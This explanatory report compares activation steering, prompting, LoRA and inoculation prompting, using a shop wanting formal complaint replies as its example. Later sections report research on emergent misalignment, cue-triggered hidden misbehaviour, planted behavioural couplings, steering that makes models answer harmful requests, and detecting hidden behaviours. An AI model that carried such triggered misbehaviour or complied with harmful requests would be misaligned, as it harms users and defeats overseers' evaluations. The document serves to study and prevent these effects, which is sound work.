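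The difference-in-means figures probably understate how well the method can work, because the team steered at layer 20 of 26. In AxBench, the same kind of vector scored 0.178 at layer 20 and 0.297 at layer 10.

The wording of a prompt also matters, and a prompt can be too strong, much like a steering vector. In the table, "prompting" means an instruction that another language model wrote for each concept. A fixed sentence telling the model to include the concept even if it made no sense raised the combined score by only 0.60. On Gemma-2-9B, the same sentence raised the concept score by 1.45, more than any other method, but it lowered relevance by 0.51, compared with 0.04 for the tailored instruction.

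### Transfer to other languages

The last column of the table divides the gain in the other languages by the gain in English. For difference-in-means vectors, this ratio is 0.101 / 0.219, or 46%. The vectors raised the concept score by about 0.31 both in English and in the other languages, but relevance fell by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the others, and fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58. LoRA showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. With SFT, by contrast, relevance fell equally in all languages, but the concept was weaker outside English.

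On Gemma-2-9B, prompting retained 95% of its gain, LoRA 94%, difference in means 88% and SFT 83%. The highest retention, 123%, came from a linear-probe vector whose gain in English was only 0.21. A weak method can retain all of a small effect, so the shop should look at the size of the gain before the percentage retained. If some of its customers write in Spanish, it also needs to check that steered Spanish replies still answer the complaint, because the formal tone may carry over better than the content.

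### Steering with ten response examples

Steering did much better in the April 2026 tests by Hsu and colleagues. They compared steering at a fixed strength, CLAS (which computes the strength from the current activation), LoRA and ReFT on 11 tasks and four models. Each method had only ten training responses per task. The table shows average scores, out of 100, on ten of the tasks.

| Model | Steering, fixed strength | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT |
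|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5 | 58.3 | 62.4 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 | 86.3 | 78.8 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.6 | 83.5 | 82.9 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.1 | 88.4 | 77.9 | 84.9 |

Fixed-strength steering scored 3 to 15 points below LoRA on every model. CLAS clearly beat LoRA on two models, scored about the same on Llama-3.1-8B, and did worse than LoRA on the smallest model. On the eleventh task, which was to make models answer harmful requests, LoRA and ReFT scored between 0 and 2, while CLAS scored 65 to 88. The training responses for that task contained only the opening of a compliant reply, so the fine-tuned models may have learned to stop there.

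The grand-vocabulary task seems closest to the shop's request. Fixed-strength steering did best on it, averaging 82, slightly ahead of CLAS and far ahead of ReFT (52) and LoRA (37). But the test prompts included an instruction to use "childlike, simple vocabulary", which each method had to override. The steering vector came from comparing prompts that asked for complex words with prompts that asked for simple ones, so adding it directly counteracts that instruction. With LoRA, the model had to learn from ten examples to ignore the instruction.

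Customers who complain don't normally ask for a casual reply, so the shop's task should be easier for LoRA. The results for another change of tone support this. When the prompt was just an instruction to rewrite a negative film review, and the aim was to make it positive, LoRA averaged 87 and fixed-strength steering averaged 86.

Prompting was also a strong baseline in the study by Hsu and colleagues, who prompted the models with an explicit instruction to do each task. Averaged over the same ten tasks, prompting scored 86.8 on Qwen2.5-7B, half a point above CLAS, but it scored below CLAS on the three Llama models. Much of the gap came from refusing toxic messages, where CLAS scored 86 to 100 and prompting scored 44 to 68. On the grand vocabulary task, prompting scored 85 on Qwen2.5-7B and 94 on Llama-3.1-70B.

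CLAS can also vary the steering within a single output, which a fixed strength cannot do. In a separate test, models had to return two edited versions of a document and an exact copy in one structured output, with, for example, the first version made negative and the second positive. A fixed strength pushed both versions the same way, and larger strengths often broke the required format. After training on ten examples, CLAS steered the two versions in opposite directions and barely steered the copy, which matched the original almost perfectly. The shop could use this to make only the first half of a reply formal when a customer complains about a late delivery and then asks whether a blender can crush ice.

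### The amount of data

Besides the ten responses, Hsu and colleagues used up to 200 more prompts per task to find the steering direction, each labelled by whether it called for the behaviour. LoRA and ReFT did not use these prompts. For most tasks the labelling took almost no effort, because the team made the prompts by attaching one of two instructions to existing text. The shop could do the same by adding "reply formally" to half of its stored complaints and "reply casually" to the other half, without writing any replies.

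LoRA caught up when it was trained on more responses. The next table shows average scores over all 11 tasks, with the number of training responses after each method's name.

| Model | CLAS, 10 | LoRA, 10 | CLAS, 100 | LoRA, 100 | CLAS, 450 | LoRA, 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 58.9 | 56.8 | 68.5 | 75.5 | 69.6 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.5 | 71.7 | 88.6 | 87.7 | 89.5 | 86.6 |
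| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 | 87.2 | 86.4 | 82.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.0 | 71.0 | 90.8 | 89.6 | 90.1 | 87.4 |

At 100 responses, LoRA was ahead on two models and about a point behind on the others. Unexpectedly, its scores then fell on all four models at 450 responses. Every run used a learning rate of 0.003, three times the rate O'Neill and colleagues found best for LoRA, so poor tuning may explain some of the fall.

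In SteerScope, LoRA also performed poorly with little data. With 24 examples per concept, its combined gain was 0.39 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.09 on Gemma-2-9B. With all 144 examples, its gains in the English tests were 0.80 and 0.69 respectively, although those tests used different questions. Prompting, which needs no examples, gained 0.79 and 1.06 in the 24-example test. PSR came closest to prompting, with gains of 0.63 and 0.91.

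On Gemma-2-9B, difference-in-means vectors reached a relatively large share of their full effect with a few examples, but the full effect was small. On Gemma-2-2B, they showed almost no gain (0.03) with 24 examples.

With so few examples, the result also depends on which ones the shop picks. SteerScope tested five different sets of 24 examples. On Gemma-2-2B, the gain from SFT on a given concept typically had a standard deviation of 0.16 across sets, compared with an average gain of 0.37. For LoRA, the standard deviation was 0.10 and the average gain was 0.39.

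### Interference with other tasks

Hsu and colleagues also trained or steered models towards one task and tested them on all 11, each with a suitable instruction in the prompt. Their published averages include the target task, so a large gain there can hide losses on other tasks. The table below shows the average change in points on only the other ten tasks, over the four models.

| Target task | Steering, fixed strength | CLAS | LoRA |
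|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step arithmetic | −7.9 | −2.8 | −2.7 |
| Refusing toxic messages | −9.4 | −18.0 | −25.8 |
| Answering harmful requests | −7.8 | −16.8 | −64.1 |

Fixed-strength steering did the least damage in two of the three cases. CLAS did more damage in those two even though its strength can vary, presumably because its ten training examples did little to train it to leave unrelated prompts alone. LoRA's loss of 64 points probably reflects the cut-off training responses more than LoRA itself, since a model that has learned to write only the opening of an answer will fail at almost any task.

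The effect of steering differed widely between models, which averages don't show. Steering towards arithmetic at a fixed strength lowered Qwen2.5-7B's scores on the other tasks by about 1 point and Llama-3.1-70B's by about 16. Scores usually fell much less on general instruction-following than on narrow tasks such as translation into two languages, so testing a steered model only on general questions could miss most of the damage.

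### Why the two studies favour different methods

In SteerScope, prompting did better than steering, and LoRA did better than difference-in-means vectors. Hsu and colleagues, however, found that a steering method beat LoRA on most models. The amount of data explains much of this difference, because in both studies LoRA was weak with few examples and competitive with a hundred or more.

The two studies also use different tasks. In SteerScope, the model must bring up an unrelated concept, which a prompt can request directly. Several tasks in the other study require the model to act against its prompt, such as by explaining a calculation when told to give only the answer. Steering has an advantage on those tasks because the vector can come from the contrast between the two opposing instructions. The shop's complaints don't require the model to bring up an unrelated concept or act against its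 prompt.

The teams also differed in where and how strongly they steered. Hsu and colleagues added vectors at every layer and, for fixed-strength steering, searched for the best strength for each task. The SteerScope team added most vectors at a single layer. In its tests of languages and training data, it used one strength per method for all concepts, whereas Wu and colleagues had chosen a strength for each concept. The number of layers alone can make a large difference. On Gemma-2-2B, PSR had a combined gain of 0.32 at one layer and 0.95 at all layers.

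Neither study adjusted the strength of LoRA or SFT in this way. Their updates can be multiplied by a factor, as Xu and colleagues did, and a smaller factor might have preserved more relevance but weakened the concept. Both studies therefore compare steering at a chosen strength with fine-tuning at whatever strength training produced.

The two headline results also use different measures. SteerScope weighs 11 side effects against the gain, whereas Hsu and colleagues score success on the task and test for interference separately. CLAS was not among SteerScope's 23 methods, so nobody has yet measured it by the same standard as the others.

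### Durability under further training

The shop may later train its model again, for instance on questions about a new product range. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering built into a model's weights still works after further training. They studied two behaviours, shorter replies and fewer refusals, in five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

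Instead of storing a constant vector, the team amplified whatever a weight matrix already wrote along a direction $d$ of length 1:

$$W' = W + a\,d\,d^\top W$$

If the original matrix adds 0.4 along $d$ and $a$ is 0.5, the edited matrix adds 0.6. If the original adds nothing along $d$, the edited one adds nothing either. For the brevity edit, $d$ was the difference between activations on prompts with and without a request for a very brief summary. All 300 test prompts included that request, so the edit shortened replies that were already short.

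The team then trained every weight in the edited models. In one case they used SFT on about 262,000 general examples, and in the other they used reinforcement learning with a model that scored the replies. The table shows average reply length in tokens.

| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then SFT | Edited, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
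| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |

If $L$ is the average length, the share of the effect that survives is

$$\frac{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{after training}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{edited}}}.$$

For Qwen3-14B after SFT, this is 4.0 / 13.7, or 29%. The average over the five models was 73% after SFT and 103% after reinforcement learning. After SFT, three models kept the whole effect, one lost most of it and one lost all of it, so the 73% average describes none of them well.

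The reinforcement learning result is more reliable than the SFT result because it has a control for brevity. After the same training, replies averaged 95.9 tokens from unedited models and 59.4 from edited ones, so the edit was still shortening replies. Glass and colleagues report no such control after SFT. If the SFT data taught the Llama models to write short answers, their replies would have stayed short whether or not the edit still worked.

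Even where the behaviour disappeared, further training had reversed very little of the edit, at most 0.79% in any run, including those on SOLAR-10.7B. The shop would therefore have to read new replies, rather than check the weights, to confirm that its model was still formal.

An earlier workshop version, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, concludes that steering persists unless the later training data contradicts it. The refusal results fit this, since about 0.1% of the SFT examples were refusals and SFT undid 69% of the edit's effect on refusals. SOLAR-10.7B fits less well, because it lost all of its brevity even though few examples called for long answers. The team did not test the conclusion directly by varying the amount of contradictory data. For the shop, any later training set full of breezy replies to complaints could undo the steering.

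These experiments don't show whether steering lasts longer than fine-tuning, because the team didn't train a comparison model to be brief through ordinary fine-tuning. One practical advantage of keeping a vector outside the weights is that the shop can recompute it after each round of training.

### Small and older models

Nearly all the models in these comparisons date from 2024, and most have fewer than 15 billion parameters. AxBench and SteerScope use only the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Llama-3.1-70B is the largest model on which any of these studies compared steering with fine-tuning. On that model, CLAS beat LoRA by 17 points across all 11 tasks with ten training responses, and by about 1 point with a hundred.

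Larger models may respond differently to steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues steered models towards content unrelated to the task. Llama-3.3-70B returned to the task mid-reply, while the steering was still on, in 3.8% of cases, compared with less than 1% for smaller models. The rate is low, and a formal tone doesn't conflict with answering a complaint, so the shop would probably see little of this.

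Prompting may benefit more from model size than the other methods. In AxBench, prompting's score rose from 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model to 1.07 on the larger, while LoRA's fell from 0.64 to 0.59. Two sizes from one family are too few to establish a trend, but larger models generally follow instructions better. The shop should therefore try a system prompt on its own model before training or steering it.

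## Changes on prompts that were not targeted

The two-by-two design can reveal leakage only if the other messages the kitchenware shop picks include some that the model is likely to get wrong. With only recipe requests, the shop may find no leakage even if the model turns formal whenever a customer mentions a broken biscuit.

### Six kinds of test prompt

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) measured leakage with six families of prompts. In its experiments, the cue for an unwanted behaviour is a system prompt, such as "You give reckless financial advice." Most of the families resemble that cue in some way without asking for the behaviour. The shop's cue is a complaint, so its test messages should resemble complaints.

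| Family | System prompt in the study | Message for the shop's test |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | None | A recipe request without the shop's usual system prompt |
| Irrelevant | An astronomer | "Can I freeze leek soup?" |
| Domain-adjacent | A banker explaining investment options | "How long is the guarantee on this kettle?" |
| Keyword-sharing | A driving instructor who warns against reckless manoeuvres | "How long should I boil cracked wheat?" |
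| Structure-matched | "You give thorough financial advice." | "My kettle arrived today with a second lid. What is it for?" |
| Negated | "You do not give reckless financial advice." | "I'm not complaining, but which way round does the filter go?" |

Each family of prompts can reveal a different mistake. A model that has learned to react to the word "cracked" will answer the wheat question formally, and one that has learned to react to any message about a delivery will answer the message about the second lid formally.

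The study used six combinations of model and traits, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In each combination, most training answers showed both a wanted trait and an unwanted one, such as French written entirely in capitals. After training, the team gave each model 50 new requests under the prompts of each family, scored the unwanted trait from 0 to 100, and averaged the scores with equal weight for each of the six families.

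Testing with only one everyday prompt would have missed much of the leakage. With inoculation prompting, a training method explained below, the model that learned French scored 11.5 for capitals when told only that it was a helpful assistant, but 31.1 across the six families of prompts.

### Emergent misalignment

Leakage can affect prompts far from the subject of the training data. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad answers to one narrow kind of request starts behaving badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when asked about subjects unrelated to code.

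Dymkiewicz and colleagues measured the effect after training on harmful advice in three fields. They sampled 25 answers to each of 48 open-ended questions and calculated the share of coherent answers that were harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this share from 3.3% to 76.0% for financial advice, from 4.0% to 59.9% for medical advice and from 7.1% to 33.9% for extreme sports. The models trained on financial advice gave coherent answers only about a third of the time, so the order of the first two fields reverses when all answers are counted, with about 25% harmful after the financial training and about 49% after the medical training.

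The bad behaviour may also be limited to prompts that resemble the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions. But when the team changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

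Developers often dilute bad data with good data, which can hide misalignment without removing it. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o's misalignment rate on plain prompts stayed below 0.4%, even with 90% insecure code. Under a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. Training on good data afterwards worked much better. After 10,000 ordinary examples, the rate under the Python prompt was 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without that prompt.

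Formality is harmless, but the same pattern could affect the shop. If the shop adds only recipe requests to its complaints, it may remove the leakage on recipes but not on questions about orders.

### Steering towards misalignment

Steering can reproduce part of this effect. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on insecure code, ran each original model and its fine-tuned version on the same coding requests, and averaged the differences between their activations. They added three times this average to the original model's activations at selected layers. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard test, that each model answered harmfully and coherently.

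| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so the result depends on what the fine-tuned model had learned.

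Cao and colleagues conclude that steering produces more severe emergent misalignment than fine-tuning. But both of their benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so they mainly measure whether a model has stopped refusing. Betley's models also misbehaved when people asked innocent questions, which is a different failure. Cao and colleagues also multiply the average shift by three when steering but leave the fine-tuned model at its ordinary strength, which makes the comparison uneven.

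The vector's effect depended heavily on its strength. In separate tests on Qwen3.5-27B, the rate of harmful, coherent answers was 0.3% at a strength of 1, 37.4% at 2.5, 12.8% at 3 and 0% at 5. At 5, the model's average coherence had fallen from 94 out of 100 to 4, and only 4 of its 313 answers were coherent enough to count, so the 0% rate reflects incoherence rather than a return to safe behaviour.

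At a strength of 1, the vector added at each layer equals the average shift that fine-tuning caused there, yet adding it had almost no effect. The average shift in those few layers therefore explains little of the fine-tuned model's behaviour. The rest may come from other layers or from differences between prompts, which averaging removes. A vector that the shop extracts from a fine-tuned model can contain everything the training changed on average, including unwanted changes.

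### Behavioural couplings

A model may also connect two behaviours, so that training one brings out the other. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (*Behavioral Couplings*, 2026) call this a behavioural coupling. They created couplings by writing 1,000 documents about an invented character with two distinct behaviours. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends.

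The team trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on these documents, mixed with ordinary web text, which had almost no visible effect on either behaviour. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions with answers in the rubber-duck style, and the models began urging users to let their friendships drift away. Across three characters and both models, the untrained behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. It stayed at 0% when the models received only the documents or only the fine-tuning.

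The coupling was fairly specific. Training Qwen on a similar behaviour that the documents did not describe, such as explaining science like a teacher, produced the unwanted behaviour in at most 10% of answers. Couplings could also form a chain. When a second set of documents linked discouraging friendships with recommending whisky, training on the rubber-duck style made the model recommend whisky in 64% of answers, although no document mentioned both the style and whisky.

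The problem also occurred when a system prompt was used instead of training. After the document training, asking Qwen for one of a character's behaviours also brought out the other in 45% to 56% of answers. Activation steering could also bring out the other behaviour.

These couplings were strong partly because the team had planted them, and each rate comes from only ten questions with ten answers each. The experiments show that a coupling can form from text, but not how common couplings are in ordinary models. If the shop's model had been trained on many accounts of formal shop assistants who refuse refunds, fine-tuning it on formal replies might make it stricter about refunds in situations those replies do not cover. To detect this, the shop has to compare what the two models offer customers as well as count formal replies.

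Hahm and colleagues found that training a model to unlearn the second behaviour can prevent it from emerging, but this requires knowing what that behaviour is.

### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes the unwanted behaviour is visible in the training data. Suppose the shop's only formal replies come from an agency that promised every customer a replacement. Inoculation prompting is a way to teach the model the formality without the promises. The shop adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You promise every customer a replacement", before every training example. It then fine-tunes the model on the agency's replies and removes the instruction before customers use the model.

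Like a steering vector applied only during training, the instruction makes the promises more probable from the start, so the weights need to change less to produce them. The error on formal wording stays about the same, so training mostly teaches the model to write formally. The model may still learn to make promises, but because it does so with the instruction present, the habit may come to depend on the instruction.

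According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), Anthropic used inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

In the experiments by Dymkiewicz and colleagues, inoculation reduced the share of harmful answers from 76.0% to 28.5% after financial training, from 59.9% to 29.3% after medical training and from 33.9% to 11.0% after training on extreme sports. Inoculation can also weaken the trait the developer wants. In a model trained to state how confident it was, it lowered the score for stating confidence from 83.4 to 67.9.

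### The return of the trait under similar instructions

The trait often returns when the prompt includes the training instruction, and sometimes when a user writes something similar. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time in the training format. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of the ten named Hitler in at most 1% of answers.

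When the team restored the instruction, the models named Hitler in nearly all answers, more reliably than the models without inoculation did. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but produced the name in 90% of answers from others. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, brought the persona back at substantial rates.

The wording of the instruction matters. With another instruction, about a well-known person from the twentieth century, the persona returned only under very similar prompts. But in models trained on insecure code under an instruction to be evil, misalignment returned under harmless prompts, including an instruction to be a direct, honest assistant. The same prompts did not cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

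Training a model on answers it wrote itself can reduce misalignment on prompts that were not targeted. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using prompts that included an instruction to answer wrongly. When general questions came with the same instruction, 11.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if it had been trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6% if it had been trained on another model's. With harmless or opposite instructions, the model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment. Qwen3-32B did not benefit similarly, so the method is not reliable.

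These failures are consistent with the kernel that explains how training spreads between similar prompts. Plain inoculation gives the model examples of the unwanted trait under one instruction, but no examples of what to do under a similar one. Likewise, a shop that trains its model only on complaints gives it no examples of how to answer similar messages that aren't complaints.

### Ordinary answers on near-miss prompts

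A near miss is a prompt that resembles the cue but should receive an ordinary answer. Dymkiewicz and colleagues' method, stratified inoculation, uses such prompts. It pairs a small set of clean answers, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one, with neutral prompts, unrelated statements, requests for the opposite behaviour and direct rejections of the inoculation instruction. All other examples keep that instruction.

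Clean answers made up 5% of the data, or about 250 examples, and the team repeated them until they filled 25% of the training run. The table compares the average leakage scores with those of plain inoculation and a model trained only on clean answers.

| Unwanted trait | Plain inoculation | Stratified inoculation | Only clean answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| Capitals | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
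| Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

Stratified inoculation leaked less in every case. The scores also count behaviour the original model already showed, so they don't measure leakage alone. Before training, the first model scored 27.8 for sycophancy under an everyday prompt, about the same as after stratified inoculation. Financial advice is different because the original model scored only 8.0. After stratified inoculation, the structure-matched prompts gave the highest scores for all three kinds of harmful advice, so the shop should include many messages worded like complaints.

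Putting the clean answers under a single neutral prompt led to more leakage on average than using varied prompts. For poetic style, it led to even more leakage than plain inoculation.

Stratified inoculation also reduced the share of harmful answers to general questions, to 12.6% after financial training, 10.6% after medical training and 2.1% after training on extreme sports. It generally preserved more of the wanted trait than plain inoculation did, except for the use of technical terms in financial answers, where the score fell from 87.9 to 80.1.

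Leakage rose substantially when some of the supposedly clean answers contained the unwanted trait, but leaving clean answers under the inoculation instruction made little difference. The shop should therefore leave out any near-miss example whose reply is partly formal.

The shop could apply the idea without an inoculation instruction by training on complaints paired with formal replies and near misses paired with breezy replies. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) used a similar design to give Qwen2.5-7B four conditional behaviours. About 90% of their training examples were ordinary, 5% contained the cue and 5% were near misses. One model answers obsessive Harry Potter fans with a quotation from Voldemort, but should answer normally when someone merely mentions the books.

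The team then trained a reference model to match each fine-tuned model's activations on ordinary prompts, and measured how far the two differed on other prompts. They expressed this difference as the number of standard deviations above the average, with both calculated on ordinary prompts. For the Harry Potter model, it was 204 on prompts with the cue and 3.7 on near misses. The separation was weaker for a political slant that required both a claim to work for the federal government and a request for a policy position, with 7.0 on prompts that met both conditions and 3.7 on near misses.

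This evidence is about activations rather than replies, and no comparison model was trained without near misses, so it is uncertain how much those examples contributed. Still, the weaker result is a reason for the shop to be careful, because a complaint also combines two things, a purchase and dissatisfaction with it. The shop's near misses should include examples with only one of these, such as a question about a guarantee and an angry remark about a television chef.

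### Learned words

Another weakness of a plain-English inoculation instruction is that any user can type it. Two studies replaced it with a new token that users cannot type. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, September 2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a "quarantine" mode, marked by a new token. They later fine-tuned the model on about 18,000 examples of risky advice, with the token in the prompts, and tested it without the token.

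The model gave risky advice in 21% of answers and showed broader misalignment in 17%. The rates were 49% and 41% for a model given the same risky-advice training and similar prompts, but not trained on the documents or the new token. Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice more and broader misalignment by about the same amount, without the 300 million tokens of extra training. Styles in the training answers, such as German or Shakespearean English, still appeared in answers to other prompts.

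The barrier also failed on some prompts that did not contain the token. An ordinary English prompt that placed the model "in quarantine mode" raised risky advice to 51% and broader misalignment to 37%. Prompts that mentioned a sandbox or a simulation had smaller effects. None of these prompts had any effect before the risky-advice training, so the fine-tuning had tied the behaviour to more than the token. The method also failed to work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model, and using six times as many documents on the 120-billion-parameter model made its results worse.

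Africa and Holmes used a much smaller intervention in November 2026. They froze the model's weights and trained only the new token's embedding, about 20 kilobytes, on roughly a thousand pairs of answers, one with the unwanted trait and one without. They then used the token alone as the inoculation instruction, mixed in clean answers as in stratified inoculation, and deleted the token before deployment.

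In some tests, training with the learned token almost completely stopped the English instruction from bringing out the trait. After stratified inoculation on sports advice, typing the instruction or a close variant made 32% of Qwen's answers misaligned, compared with 0.1% after training with the learned token. Putting the token back restored the trait, so the method hides the trait without deleting it.

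O'Brien and colleagues may have had less success because their prompts placed the token in an English sentence. When Africa and Holmes attached their token to an English instruction, the trait in Gemma remained linked to the English words, and typing that instruction brought the trait back in 28% of answers.

Blocking the cue did little to reduce leakage on prompts without the cue. Across sports and financial advice, average leakage on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.129 with the learned token and 0.126 with an English instruction and the same clean examples. The method also failed on sycophancy. Qwen agreed with users' wrong answers 27.4% of the time, compared with 17.7% after stratified inoculation and 29.8% with no inoculation. The method failed on harassment too, where typing the English instruction had more effect than it did after stratified inoculation. On OLMo, the wanted trait appeared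 in 15% to 49% of answers, compared with about 50% for stratified inoculation.

The shop could use a learned token for the agency's habit of promising replacements, but not for formality, because the model still has to respond formally when customers complain.

### Drift along a trait direction

Africa and Holmes suggest that a model leaks whatever it learned without tying it to the instruction. To test this, they compared six training methods by their drift, the average movement along a trait's direction on prompts without a cue. The trait was recklessness, and they measured drift at the start of the answer. Methods with more drift tended to leak more. The rank correlation between drift and leakage, which is 1 when both put the methods in the same order, ranged from 0.49 to 0.94 across three models and two kinds of advice. With only six methods in each comparison, a correlation of 0.49 could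 easily arise by chance, but all six correlations were positive.

The shop can check for leakage early by measuring drift along its formality vector, which requires no generated replies or judge model. If the average drift is 0.6 on complaints and 0.2 on recipe requests, leakage is likely enough to justify reading some replies. Drift near zero doesn't rule out leakage, because the model may have become more formal along another direction.

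A direction for a character trait is also called a persona vector. The term comes from *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Arditi and colleagues on monitoring and controlling such traits. Dymkiewicz and colleagues credit that paper with preventative steering, which means adding a vector for an unwanted trait during training and removing it afterwards.

An imprecise vector can keep the model from learning some of what it should. Suppose activations must move by (0.6, 0.4) to fit the agency's replies, where the first number is formality and the second is the tendency to promise replacements. If the shop adds 0.4 times the vector (0, 1) during training, the weights only have to supply the formality, (0.6, 0). But if promises usually come in formal language, the shop's vector might be (0.3, 0.95). Adding 0.4 times that vector supplies (0.12, 0.38) and leaves (0.48, 0.02) for the weights.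 The model then makes hardly any extra promises, but it also learns a fifth less formality than it should.

Africa and Holmes found a severe version of this side effect with a related method, the inoculation adapter, which replaces the vector with a separate LoRA that expresses the unwanted trait during training and is absent afterwards. On sports advice, the adapter made the English instruction less effective at bringing back the unwanted trait on two of three models, but it also erased the trait they wanted to keep. A single vector is a smaller intervention than a LoRA and may have a milder side effect, but the shop would still have to check that replies to complaints are as formal as they would be without the vector.
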